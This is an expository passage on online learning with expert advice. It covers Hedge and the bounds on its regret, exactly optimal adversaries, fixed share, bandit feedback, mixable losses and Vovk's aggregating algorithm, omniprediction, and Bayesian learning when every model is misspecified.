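With η = ln(1 + √((2 ln N)/L*)), where L* is the best expert's total loss, the regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For ten experts, the regret is at most 2.3 if the best expert has no losses, 24 if its total loss is 100, and 70 if it is 1,000. Over 10,000 rounds, this improves on the general bound of 107 as long as the best expert's loss is less than about a quarter of the number of rounds. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most about 126, half the weighted majority bound.

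This η depends on L*, which the learner doesn't know in advance. The learner can instead adjust η over time using the loss of the best expert so far, but the simplest version of this doubles the main term. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit Yaroshinski, El-Yaniv and Seiden with an analysis in which the extra factor disappears as L* grows.

### Exactly optimal play

Hedge matches the coin-flip bound only when there are many experts, so a better strategy might exist for a few. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, looked for the exactly optimal strategy. They count gains instead of losses, so regret is the best expert's total gain minus the learner's. In their main version, the game ends after each round with a small fixed probability, so neither the learner nor the adversary knows which round will be the last.

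They show that the strongest adversary can always give every expert the same expected gain in the next round. The learner's choice of expert then makes no difference, and the expected regret is the expected gap between the leader's total gain and the average total gain of all the experts. Usually both totals are expected to rise by the same amount, so the gap doesn't grow on average. It grows on average only when two or more experts are tied for the lead, because the highest total then rises if any one of them gains. The adversary therefore tries to make ties for the lead as frequent as possible.

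With two experts, the way to force the most regret is to toss a coin each round and let exactly one of them gain, as Cover found in 1965. Over 10,000 rounds, this forces a regret of about 40, whereas tossing an independent coin for each expert forces about 28.

For more experts, Gravin and colleagues proposed an adversary called COMB. It ranks the experts by total gain and tosses a coin. On heads, each odd-ranked expert gains 1, and on tails, each even-ranked expert gains 1. They conjectured that COMB is optimal in the long run for any number of experts.

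For two and three experts, the learner's best reply is to follow each expert with the probability that it will finish in the lead if the optimal adversary keeps playing. The learner can do this by simulating the rest of the game with coin tosses and following whichever expert wins. This strategy is related to Hannan's optimal strategy for matching pennies. Gravin and colleagues prove that neither Hedge nor any mixture of Hedge algorithms with different learning rates is exactly optimal.

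Calder and Drenska give the exact optimum for up to five experts, when the number of rounds is large. For 10,000 rounds their formulas give these values:

| Experts | Smallest regret any learner can guarantee | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 69 | 90 |

The optimum is about a third below Hedge's bound for two experts and about a quarter below it for five. Calder and Drenska also show that the optimum approaches √((T/2) ln N) as the number of experts grows, so the relative gap shrinks toward zero.

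The conjecture about COMB appears to be false. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang proved in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy* (2019) that COMB is optimal for four experts in the game that ends at a random time. But Chase found strong computer evidence in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy* (2019) that it is not optimal for five. A different pattern, in which the experts ranked first and third gain together and the other three gain together, forced more regret.

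In September 2026 Calder and Drenska proved that this pattern is optimal for five experts. *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026) covers the game that ends after a random number of rounds, and *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (2026) covers the game with a known number of rounds. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos independently solved the random-length game in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (2026).

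In October 2026 Calder and Drenska proved that with six or more experts, no adversary strategy that looks only at the experts' ranks is optimal. The proof eliminates the possible patterns:

1. An expert far behind the rest hardly affects the regret. An optimal pattern for six experts must therefore treat the top five as the optimal pattern for five does, with the first and third gaining together and the second, fourth and fifth gaining together.
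2. When one expert is far ahead, an optimal pattern can let at most one other expert gain along with it. The sixth expert therefore can't join the first and third.
3. This leaves only the first and third against all the others. Calder and Drenska examine positions in which three experts are tied for the lead and the rest are tied behind them. There, the pattern would require the optimal regret to curve more sharply than the game's equations allow.

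Choosing at random among several rank patterns, with fixed probabilities, doesn't help the adversary either. The adversary's best strategy must depend on how far apart the experts are, and nobody yet knows what it is. When one expert has a large lead, however, Calder and Drenska can describe the learner's optimal play. The probability of following each of the others falls exponentially with the size of the lead, as it does in Hedge.

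### When the best expert changes

Keeping up with the best single expert helps little if no single expert is good throughout. Suppose there are two experts and 10,000 rounds. Expert A is right for the first 5,000 rounds and wrong afterwards, and B does the opposite. Each loses 5,000 in total. Hedge also loses about 5,000, so it has almost no regret, but a learner that switched from A to B after round 5,000 would lose nothing. Hedge doesn't switch in time because by then it has given B almost no weight, and B needs nearly 5,000 more rounds to catch up.

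The fixed share algorithm, which Jun and Ohn credit to Herbster and Warmuth (1998), adds one step to Hedge. After updating the weights, the learner takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among all N experts, so every expert always has at least α/N of the total. In the example, with the recommended settings (η about 0.096 and α = 1/9,999), B has as much weight as A about 70 rounds after the change.

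Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound the learner's loss against any schedule of experts that changes at most m times, such as "A until round 5,000, then B". The excess is at most

√((T/2) × [(m + 1) ln N + (T − 1) H(m/(T − 1))]), where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

The term with H reflects the number of ways to place the changes. In the example with A and B, the bound is 241. With ten experts, it is 107 if there are no changes and 533 if there are five, an average of 0.053 a round. Average regret can still tend to zero when the number of changes grows with T, as long as that number grows a little more slowly than T.

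A direct way to get such a guarantee is to run Hedge with every schedule as an expert. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and five changes, there are about 5 × 10²³ schedules, but fixed share needs only ten weights. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that fixed share chooses with exactly the same probabilities as Hedge would if it ran on every possible schedule, with unequal starting weights. Each schedule's starting weight is the probability that a random process would produce it. The process picks a first expert at random, and in each later round it keeps the same expert with probability 1 − α or picks again from all N with probability α. Schedules with few changes therefore start with more weight. The learner has to choose α beforehand, and the best value is about m/T, so choosing it well requires a rough estimate of how often the best expert will change.

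Jun and Ohn use the method to choose the settings of Bayesian learners. Each of their experts updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or a variant, with its own prior and its own learning rate, which controls how strongly each observation counts. The right learning rate can depend heavily on how wrong the model is, but users usually have to choose it before seeing any data. Their learner instead combines the experts, weighting each by how well it has predicted, and can add the fixed-share step to keep every weight above zero.

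### Seeing only the chosen option

Hedge uses the loss of every expert, but with bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Suppose a doctor can give one of K treatments and has N rules, each of which recommends a treatment for every patient. The treatments are the options, or "arms", and the rules are the experts. After treating a patient, the doctor learns the loss of every rule that recommended the treatment given, but not the losses of the other rules.

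Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire adapted Hedge to this problem in 2002 with an algorithm called Exp4. It estimates the chosen arm's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that arm, and estimates every other arm's loss as zero. If the learner chooses an arm with probability 0.2 and sees a loss of 1, the estimate is 5. Since the learner chooses that arm only a fifth of the time, the estimates are right on average. Each expert then receives the estimated loss of the arm it recommended, and the weights change as in Hedge. The estimates are noisy, which raises the regret. Exp4's regret bound is of order √(TK ln N), compared with √(T ln N) for Hedge.

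Kale improved this to √(TK ln(N/K)) in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013), which studies learners that can consult only some of the experts in each round. For years the best lower bound was smaller than Kale's rate by a factor of up to √(ln K). Seldin and Lugosi, who proved that lower bound, conjectured that it was the optimal rate. Chase, Ito and Mehalel refuted the conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2026) by proving that no learner can improve on Kale's rate by more than a constant factor.

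Chase and colleagues divide the experts into about K/2 groups and give each group its own pair of arms. In each round, exactly one arm of each pair is right. One expert is right with probability ½ + ε, for a small ε, and the rest guess at random. To keep up with this expert, the learner has to find its group. Playing either arm of a pair reveals which of the two was right, but nothing about the other pairs. Checking one group takes on the order of ln(N/K)/ε² rounds, so checking all of them takes about K ln(N/K)/ε². If ε is just small enough that this exceeds T, the learner doesn't find the group in time. It then loses about ε per round, which adds up to √(TK ln(N/K)).

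The construction requires an adaptive adversary because it keeps a group's advice the same until the learner plays one of that group's arms. This prevents the learner from gathering information about a group while playing arms outside it. The same lower bound for an oblivious adversary is still a conjecture.

With ten arms, 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 680, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 260 under full information. The regret still depends on the number of experts only through a logarithm, because each observed loss helps evaluate every expert that recommended the chosen arm. A learner with few arms can therefore use a very large number of experts, even though it sees only one loss in each round.

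## When can the cost of not knowing the best expert stay constant?

Hedge's regret grows with √T because some experts get lucky, but how much luck helps them depends on the loss function. Suppose 1,000 experts predict a fair coin for 10,000 rounds, each announcing 0 or 1 by tossing their own coin. Under absolute loss, a learner that always announces ½ loses 5,000, and the luckiest expert loses about 4,838. Under squared loss, the learner loses only ¼ per round, or 2,500 in total. The experts' losses don't change, because their errors are always 0 or 1, so the luckiest expert loses over 2,300 more than the learner.

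Under squared loss, experts who make less extreme predictions can still beat the learner, but only by a limited amount. Squared loss is one of the losses for which Vovk's 1990 method keeps the regret below a constant, no matter how long the game lasts. Such losses are called "mixable".

### Mixable losses

Suppose the learner gives expert i a weight p(i), where the weights add up to 1, and the expert announces the forecast f(i). For each possible outcome y, define the mix loss as

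m(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ p(i) exp(−η × loss(f(i), y)).

The mix loss is an average of the experts' losses that leans towards the smaller ones. It never exceeds the ordinary weighted average, and it falls as η grows. A loss function is η-mixable if, for any forecasts and any weights, there is a single forecast q with

loss(q, y) ≤ m(y) for every outcome y.

The learner has to choose its forecast q before it knows the outcome y, so q must meet a separate target for each possible outcome. A larger η makes the targets harder to meet. A loss is mixable if it is η-mixable for some η above 0.

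For example, take two experts with equal weight, one predicting 0 and the other 1, and let η = 2. The target is 0.283 for both outcomes. Under squared loss, the forecast ½ loses 0.25 whatever happens, so it meets both targets. Under absolute loss, a forecast q loses q if the outcome is 0 and 1 − q if it is 1. These losses add up to 1, so one is at least 0.5, and no forecast meets both targets. A smaller η raises the targets, but they stay below 0.5 for every η above 0, so absolute loss is not mixable.

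### The aggregating algorithm

Vovk's aggregating algorithm uses the same weights as Hedge, and W again stands for their sum. In each round the learner does three things:

1. It computes the mix loss m(y) for each possible outcome, with p(i) = w(i)/W.
2. It announces a forecast whose loss is at most m(y) for every y. This is the substitution step.
3. It sees the outcome and multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × that expert's loss).

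The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. The sum inside the mix loss, for the outcome that actually occurs, is exactly the factor by which W shrinks in step 3. The mix loss in each round is therefore (1/η) × (ln W before the round − ln W after it). When we add up all T rounds, the values in between cancel, and since W starts at N,

total mix loss = (1/η)(ln N − ln W at the end).

As in Hedge's proof, W ends no lower than exp(−ηL*), the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is L*. The total mix loss is then at most L* + (ln N)/η. The learner never loses more than the mix loss, so

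regret ≤ (ln N)/η.

A learner that follows an expert at random, as in Hedge, has an expected loss equal to the weighted average of the experts' losses. The term ηT/8 in Hedge's bound covers the gap between that average and the mix loss. The aggregating algorithm has no such gap, so the learner has no reason to lower η in long games. The best choice is the largest η for which the loss is mixable, and the learner can make it without knowing T.

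The constant bound holds only for a learner that merges the forecasts. If a learner picks one expert at random, its expected loss is still the ordinary weighted average of the experts' losses, even if the loss is mixable. Jun and Ohn draw the same distinction for Bayesian learners. Regret is constant when the combined forecast is scored, but the regret bound grows as √T when it applies to the average loss under the learner's beliefs.

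### Log loss and Bayes' rule

Under log loss with η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, so the mix loss is minus the logarithm of the weighted average of those probabilities. A learner that predicts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts therefore has a loss equal to the mix loss for every outcome. Any other forecast gives less probability to at least one outcome, and its loss exceeds the mix loss if that outcome occurs.

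Step 3 now multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to what happened, which is Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the Bayesian guarantee of ln(1/π(h)) equals the aggregating algorithm's bound, ln N.

In the example of five rainy and dry days, the three experts gave probabilities of 0.020, 0.031 and 0.205 to the whole sequence of weather. The Bayesian learner gives it their average, 0.086. The learner's total log loss is 2.46, so its regret against Expert C is 0.87, which is below the bound of ln 3, or 1.10.

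Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, describe the factor exp(−η × loss) as a generalisation of the Bayesian likelihood. For losses other than log loss, the algorithm updates its weights as if this factor were a probability, although it usually isn't one.

The ln N bound can also be used when the experts form a continuous family, such as all possible biases of a coin. For a smooth family with d parameters, a grid of parameter values spaced about 1/√T apart is enough. This grid has about T^(d/2) points, so the bound becomes (d/2) ln T. The regret is no longer constant, but it grows very slowly. With one parameter and a million rounds, it is about 7.

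### The geometry, and squared loss

For two outcomes, we can draw the condition for mixability. We plot each forecast q as a point whose coordinates are its losses under outcomes 0 and 1. As q goes from 0 to 1, the point traces a curve. We then replace each coordinate by exp(−η × loss). Small losses become large coordinates, so the pairs of losses that the learner can match or beat now lie on or below the new curve.

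This change turns the mix loss into an ordinary weighted average of the experts' points. The loss is therefore η-mixable exactly when every weighted average of points on the exponentiated curve lies on or below it, which means that the region under the curve is convex.

- For log loss with η = 1, the points are (1 − q, q), which form a straight line. The condition just holds, and any larger η bends the curve inwards.
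- For absolute loss, the coordinates are exp(−ηq) and exp(−η(1 − q)). Their product is always exp(−η), so the curve is a hyperbola, which bends inwards for every η.

For squared loss, the coordinates are exp(−ηq²) and exp(−η(1 − q)²). Dividing their derivatives shows that the steepness of the curve at q is

((1 − q)/q) × exp(η(2q − 1)).

As q rises, the point moves up and to the left, so the curve bends outwards if it keeps getting less steep. The logarithm of the steepness changes at the rate 2η − 1/(q(1 − q)). Since 1/(q(1 − q)) is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 4, this rate is never positive when η ≤ 2. Squared loss on binary outcomes is therefore η-mixable for every η up to 2.

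The regret under squared loss is then at most ½ ln N. With 1,000 experts, it stays below 3.5 however long the game lasts, and with a million experts it stays below 7. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, give a general formula for the largest η, which yields these values:

| Loss | If y = 0 | If y = 1 | Largest η | Regret bound, 1,000 experts |
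|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln(1 − q) | −ln q | 1 | 6.9 |
| Squared | q² | (1 − q)² | 2 | 3.5 |
| Hellinger | 1 − √(1 − q) | 1 − √q | √2 | 4.9 |
| Absolute | q | 1 − q | none | 186 over 10,000 rounds (Hedge) |

Squared loss is also mixable when the outcome can be any number in a known interval from a to b. According to *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice*, η can then be as large as 2/(b − a)². The regret bound becomes ½(b − a)² ln N, which is ½ ln N times the largest possible loss in one round. This guarantee does not hold if the outcomes are unbounded.

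For binary outcomes, the substitution step under squared loss allows any forecast between 1 − √m(1) and √m(0). One convenient choice is

q = ½ + (m(0) − m(1))/2.

On the five days of weather, this rule has a total squared loss of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the plain average and 0.41 for Expert C. Its regret of 0.40 is below the bound of ½ ln 3, or 0.55.

### Why not just average the forecasts?

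Under log loss, the weighted average of the forecasts always meets the targets. Under squared loss with η = 2, it sometimes doesn't, as Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth show with two cases in which the weighted average is ½:

- One expert announces 0 with weight 2/7, and the other announces 0.7 with weight 5/7. The learner must announce more than 0.52.
- One expert announces 0.3 with weight 5/7, and the other announces 1 with weight 2/7. The learner must announce less than 0.48.

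No rule that uses only the weighted average can satisfy both requirements. The learner also needs to know how the forecasts are spread around it.

A loss is η-exp-concave if the weighted average of the experts' forecasts always meets the targets, or equivalently if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) compares this definition with mixability, which requires only that some forecast meets the targets. Every η-exp-concave loss is therefore η-mixable, but the converse is false.

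For squared loss, exp(−η(q − y)²) is concave in q between 0 and 1 only if η is at most ½. A learner that uses the plain weighted average therefore has a regret bound of 2 ln N instead of ½ ln N. With 1,000 experts, the bound is 13.8 instead of 3.5.

Averaging is still useful when forecasts are points in a high-dimensional space, because the learner doesn't have to search for a forecast that meets the targets. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes how to cover the space with a fine grid and treat each grid point as an expert. With N grid points in d dimensions, ln N is of order d ln T, so the regret stays small. But N can grow exponentially with d, and the learner needs a weight for each grid point.

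### The best possible constant

No learner can improve on the aggregating algorithm's bound. For squared loss, Haussler and colleagues show this with a more careful version of the coin-tossing experts. The outcomes are fair coin tosses, so the learner can do no better on average than announce ½. In each round, every expert independently announces ½ + h or ½ − h at random. Announcing these values instead of ½ adds h² per round to an expert's average loss, or Th² over T rounds. But luck also reduces the loss of the luckiest of N experts by about h√(2T ln N) when N is large. The difference between this reduction and the added loss is largest at h = √((ln N)/(2T)), where it equals ½ ln N.

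With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this h is about 0.019, so the experts announce about 0.48 or 0.52. Bolder experts do worse because the added loss grows with the square of h, while the gain from luck grows only in proportion to h.

Under absolute loss, every forecast between 0 and 1 has the same expected loss of ½ when the coin is fair. The experts can therefore announce 0 or 1 without increasing their expected loss, and the luckiest of them does better than expected by an amount of order √(T ln N). Haussler and colleagues prove that the regret must grow at least this fast whenever, for some probability of the outcome, two different forecasts both minimize the expected loss.

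Their lower bound on the constant applies to large numbers of experts and rounds. A theorem by Chris Watkins, which Vovk and Zhdanov (2009) prove in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, covers any number of experts from two upwards. It states that the smallest regret any learner can guarantee for all T is exactly (ln N)/η*, where η* is the largest η for which the loss is mixable. The proof turns a small pool of experts into a large one:

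1. Suppose a learner could guarantee a regret of at most a against N experts, with a smaller than (ln N)/η*.
2. Given N² experts, the learner could divide them into N groups of N, merge each group, and then merge the N results. Its regret would be at most 2a.
3. Repeating this gives a regret of at most ka against N^k experts. The logarithm of the number of experts also grows k times, so the ratio of regret to ln N stays below 1/η* for pools of any size.
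4. Vovk had already shown that this is impossible for large enough pools.

If a loss isn't mixable, the same argument rules out any constant bound on regret. So under mild conditions on the loss, constant regret is possible if and only if the loss is mixable.

Updating the weights differently doesn't help either. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the trade-off behind Hedge's weights with another measure of distance gives other algorithms. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (Mhammedi, 2018) shows that any loss for which one of these algorithms achieves constant regret is mixable in Vovk's sense, and that Vovk's version has the lowest worst-case regret.

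### Mixability as curvature

Before exponentiation, the curve of losses is a straight line for absolute loss but bends for log loss and squared loss. *The Geometry of Mixability* (2023) expresses the largest η as the smallest ratio, over all forecasts, of the curvature of the loss curve to that of the log loss curve. A straight line has no curvature, so the ratio for absolute loss is 0.

This comparison applies to proper losses, for which a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p minimizes expected loss by announcing p. Log loss and squared loss are both proper. Van Erven, Reid and Williamson (2012), in *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss*, calculate the ratio from the Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss possible when the chance of rain is p. For squared loss the Bayes risk is p(1 − p), and its second derivative is −2. For log loss it is −p ln p − (1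 − p) ln(1 − p), and its second derivative is −1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing the log loss derivative by the squared loss derivative gives 1/(2p(1 − p)). Its smallest value is 2, at p = ½, which agrees with the calculation above.

The Bayes risk of absolute loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It has a corner at ½, where the best forecast jumps from 0 to 1. If a learner is unsure whether the chance of rain is 0.49 or 0.51 and forecasts ½, its expected loss is 0.01 above the minimum in either case. Under squared loss, the excess is only 0.0001.

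Squared loss has a larger η than log loss only because its values are smaller. Van Erven and colleagues compare losses by rescaling each one so that its highest Bayes risk is 1, which gives η = ln 2 (about 0.69) for log loss and η = 0.5 for squared loss. They prove that, under some continuity and smoothness conditions, no proper loss has a larger η than log loss on this scale. They also show that averaging two η-mixable proper losses gives another η-mixable loss, so a forecaster who cares about both squared loss and log loss can still have constant regret.

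### When the loss is not mixable

For losses such as absolute loss, *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability* (Kalnishkan and Vyugin, 2005) replaces the exponential average with an ordinary one. Its weak aggregating algorithm weights each expert by exp(−c × past loss/√t) in round t, so the learning rate falls over time. It then announces a forecast whose loss, for every possible outcome, is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses on that outcome.

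Such a forecast always exists if the set of loss pairs that the learner can match is convex before exponentiation. Absolute loss meets this condition because its curve is a straight line. If no single loss exceeds L, the algorithm's regret is at most 2L√(T ln N) for a suitable c. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and L = 1, this bound is 526, compared with 186 for Hedge. It is larger partly because the learner doesn't need to know T.

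Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove that this convexity is also necessary. If it fails, there are two strategies such that any deterministic learner falls behind at least one of them by an amount proportional to T. Cover's example is such a case, because a learner that must announce exactly 0 or 1 has only two points to choose from and none between them.

Unbounded losses can need an extra step. Under an ordinary weighted average, an expert with a tiny weight can still increase the learner's loss without limit by risking an enormous loss. Kalnishkan and Vyugin replace each extreme forecast with a nearby one whose loss has an upper limit, which adds at most a small ε to the loss in each round. The learner reduces ε over time, and its average regret still tends to zero, although the theorem gives no fixed rate. Log loss is also unbounded, but the aggregating algorithm handles it without this step because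 its exponential average gives little influence to very large losses.

### Bookmakers as experts

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the aggregating algorithm with bookmakers as the experts and the Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to the possible outcomes. If a match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, the forecast (½, ¼, ¼) loses ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375 when the home team wins. They proved that this loss is mixable with η up to 1 for any finite number of outcomes, so the regret is at most ln N. With two outcomes, the Brier loss is twice the squared loss in the table, so its largest η is 1 instead of 2.

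In the substitution step, the algorithm finds a level s such that the amounts by which s exceeds the mix losses add up to 2. It gives each outcome a probability equal to half of its amount, or zero if the outcome's mix loss is above s.

The bookmakers' odds first had to be converted to probabilities. The inverse of the odds is roughly a probability, but the inverses add up to more than 1 because of the bookmaker's profit margin. In football the excess was usually between 5% and 15%. Vovk and Zhdanov raised the inverse odds to a power that makes them add up to exactly 1. For every bookmaker, this gave a lower total loss than dividing them by their sum.

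The football data covered four seasons of English league matches, and the tennis data covered tournaments from 2004 to 2007. The table gives the largest amount by which each method's total loss exceeded that of the best bookmaker at any point in the sequence.

| | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 8,999 | 10,087 |
| Bookmakers | 8 | 4 |
| Best possible guarantee, ln N | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Aggregating algorithm | 1.23 | 1.11 |
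| Weighted average, η chosen to minimize its own bound | 1.41 | 2.06 |
| Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

The aggregating algorithm's regret reached 59% of its ln N bound in football and 80% in tennis, so the bound isn't far from what happens on real data. The simpler weighted average did just as well with η = 1, though it has no guarantee at that setting. With the theoretically recommended η, its regret exceeded ln N in tennis. Hedge's regret exceeded ln N on both sets of matches at every learning rate. Follow-the-leader's regret also exceeded ln N on both, slightly in football and by a lot in tennis.

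The bookmakers were very similar. In football their total losses ranged only from 5,585.7 to 5,596.6, so following the worst bookmaker instead of the best would have added only about 11 to the total loss over four seasons. The tests therefore show that the bound is realistic, but they give little evidence of how much the method helps when some experts are much worse than others. Vovk and Zhdanov also tried three simple methods, including a plain average and Bayes' rule for log loss. Each failed badly on some natural part of the data, though none did badly throughout.

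### One forecast for many losses

The aggregating algorithm merges forecasts for one loss function, but people often use the same forecast for different purposes. A farmer and an event organiser may both read the same rain forecast and lose very different amounts when it is wrong. A forecaster who doesn't know the users' loss functions wants low regret under all of them at once. This problem is called omniprediction.

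One forecaster can have constant regret under every loss on a finite list of M mixable proper losses. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) cites a 2009 result by Chernov and Vovk in which the regret under each loss is of order (ln N + ln M)/η*, where η* is the largest η for which that loss is mixable. The bound therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of losses.

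In October 2026 Liu and colleagues showed that, for binary outcomes, a single forecaster can achieve regret of order T^(1/3) (ln N)^(2/3)/η* on all mixable proper losses at once, ignoring factors of ln T. They also proved that no forecaster can improve on the rate T^(1/3) for all these losses at once, even with only two experts. This rate lies between constant regret and Hedge's √T. Over a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000.

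The algorithm breaks each loss into simple threshold losses. A threshold loss at v depends on the forecast only through whether it is above or below v. For example, an organiser who cancels an event if the chance of rain reaches 30% faces a threshold loss at 0.3. Every mixable proper loss is a weighted combination of threshold losses, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The weight at v is the curvature of the Bayes risk there, and the loss is η-mixable exactly when that weight is at most 1/(ηv(1 − v)) at essentially every v. The forecaster runs a version of Hedge that treats each pair of an expert and a threshold as a separate expert.

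For the lower bound, the adversary divides the game into K phases, each with a different chance of rain. One expert always forecasts slightly too high and the other slightly too low, and in each phase random variation in the weather favours one of them. Since the learner must do well under every loss, the adversary can pick the loss after seeing all the outcomes. It picks one with most of its curvature on the phases that favoured the same expert, so each of these phases adds a constant amount to the learner's regret. To single out phases in this way, the adversary must keep their chances of rain about √(K/T) apart. All K chances must fit between 0 and 1, so K can't be much larger than T^(1/3).

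Some restriction on the losses is necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that for any forecaster, some sequence of outcomes and some proper loss with values between 0 and 1 make the expected regret against only two experts at least T/12. A proper loss can jump at any threshold, so the adversary halves an interval of possible thresholds after every outcome. Whatever the outcomes are, some threshold remains at which one of the two experts has made no mistakes.

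A forecaster can get the wider guarantee and keep constant regret under familiar losses. Liu and colleagues combine the methods into one algorithm whose regret is of order ln N for squared loss and log loss, T^(1/3) for every other mixable proper loss, and √T for the 0-1 loss, again ignoring factors of ln T.

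## What does low regret guarantee when every available model is wrong?

Even if every hypothesis is false, a Bayesian learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most −ln π(h), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. This is because the learner's probability for a whole sequence of events is the prior-weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities for it, so it is at least π(h) times the sequence's probability under h.

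Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can still go wrong when no hypothesis is true:

- The posterior, meaning the learner's updated probabilities for the hypotheses, may swing back and forth for ever.
- The forecasts may not be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which it announces a 70% chance of rain.
- Estimates of statistics such as the mean may be arbitrarily bad.
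- Estimates of latent variables, which the learner infers but never observes, may be bad.
- The learner may identify the wrong causal structure.

### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a learner has two models of a coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, and starts with equal weight on each. The coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior therefore depends only on how far heads are ahead of tails:

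| Heads minus tails | Weight on the 0.6 model | Learner's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.597 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.600 |

The lead moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each flip. This random walk keeps returning to zero but wanders further and further away between returns, so the learner keeps switching between being nearly certain of one model and nearly certain of the other. After 10,000 flips, there is a 91% chance that the learner gives more than 99% of the weight to one model, although both are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses the same situation with models of 0.2 and 0.8, and cites a conjecture by Yang that this effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

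The forecasts aren't calibrated either. In the long run, nearly all of them are close to 0.4 or 0.6, but the coin lands heads half the time in both cases.

The learner's regret against the better of the two models never reaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). On a fair coin, a forecast of ½ loses 0.693 nats per flip, while either model loses 0.714 on average. Each model therefore falls behind that forecast by about 0.02 nats per flip, or 204 over 10,000 flips. The model that happens to fit the flips better still trails by about 188 on average, and so does the learner, because its loss stays within 0.69 of that model's. If the learner had included ½ as a third model with equal weight, it would never have been more than ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, behind that forecast.

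The posterior would also have settled if the class had contained a true model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves this for independent observations and a countable class of distinct theories, as long as the true theory has positive prior probability. But forecasts can still be accurate when the posterior doesn't settle. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes a class in which every model is wrong but some come arbitrarily close to the truth. The posterior never settles on any of them, and it is always wrong about whether the pattern 0, 1, 0 can occur, yet its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. In the coin example, by contrast, both models stay a fixed distance from the truth.

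### Means, hidden variables and causes

Log loss depends only on the probability a model gave to what happened, so it may not reflect errors that matter for other purposes. Suppose a quantity is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is ½. Model A gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.495 each, and gives the remaining 0.01 to the value 1,000,000. Model B gives 0 a probability of 0.4 and 1 a probability of 0.6. Compared with the true probabilities, A loses about 0.01 nats more per round on average and B about 0.02 more. After 10,000 rounds, the learner puts almost all its weight on A and estimates the mean at about 10,000, though it has never seen a value above 1. Replacing the million with a larger number makes the estimate arbitrarily bad without changing the log loss.

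The choice of method also matters more when the model is wrong. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) considers economic models that place more conditions on the data than they have parameters to fit. If such a model is correct, different estimators converge to the same value and differ only in efficiency, but if it is wrong, they converge to different values, so collecting more data doesn't bring their estimates together.

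Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. If y = x² and the data cover x from 0 to 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If they cover x from 2 to 3, the slope is 5. The first line predicts 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The same thing happens with unlimited data, so this isn't overfitting.

Latent variables raise a further problem because no observation directly corrects the learner's estimates of them. In another of Steinhardt's examples, an analyst infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy. People like cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, such as a poster that the shop puts up every summer. It may also underestimate how much the drinks differ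 in value, because smaller differences make the unexplained variation look like noise. Its sales forecasts could still be good as long as the shop keeps changing its posters with the seasons.

The forecasts would fail if the shop put up the poster in January. Predicting the effect of such a change requires the right causal structure, but log loss scores only the forecasts. If every model with the right causes has, say, the wrong shape of curve, a model with the wrong causes may fit better and end up with all the weight. According to *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025), incorrect likelihoods are ubiquitous in causal work with complex observational data and can make the posterior biased or misleading.

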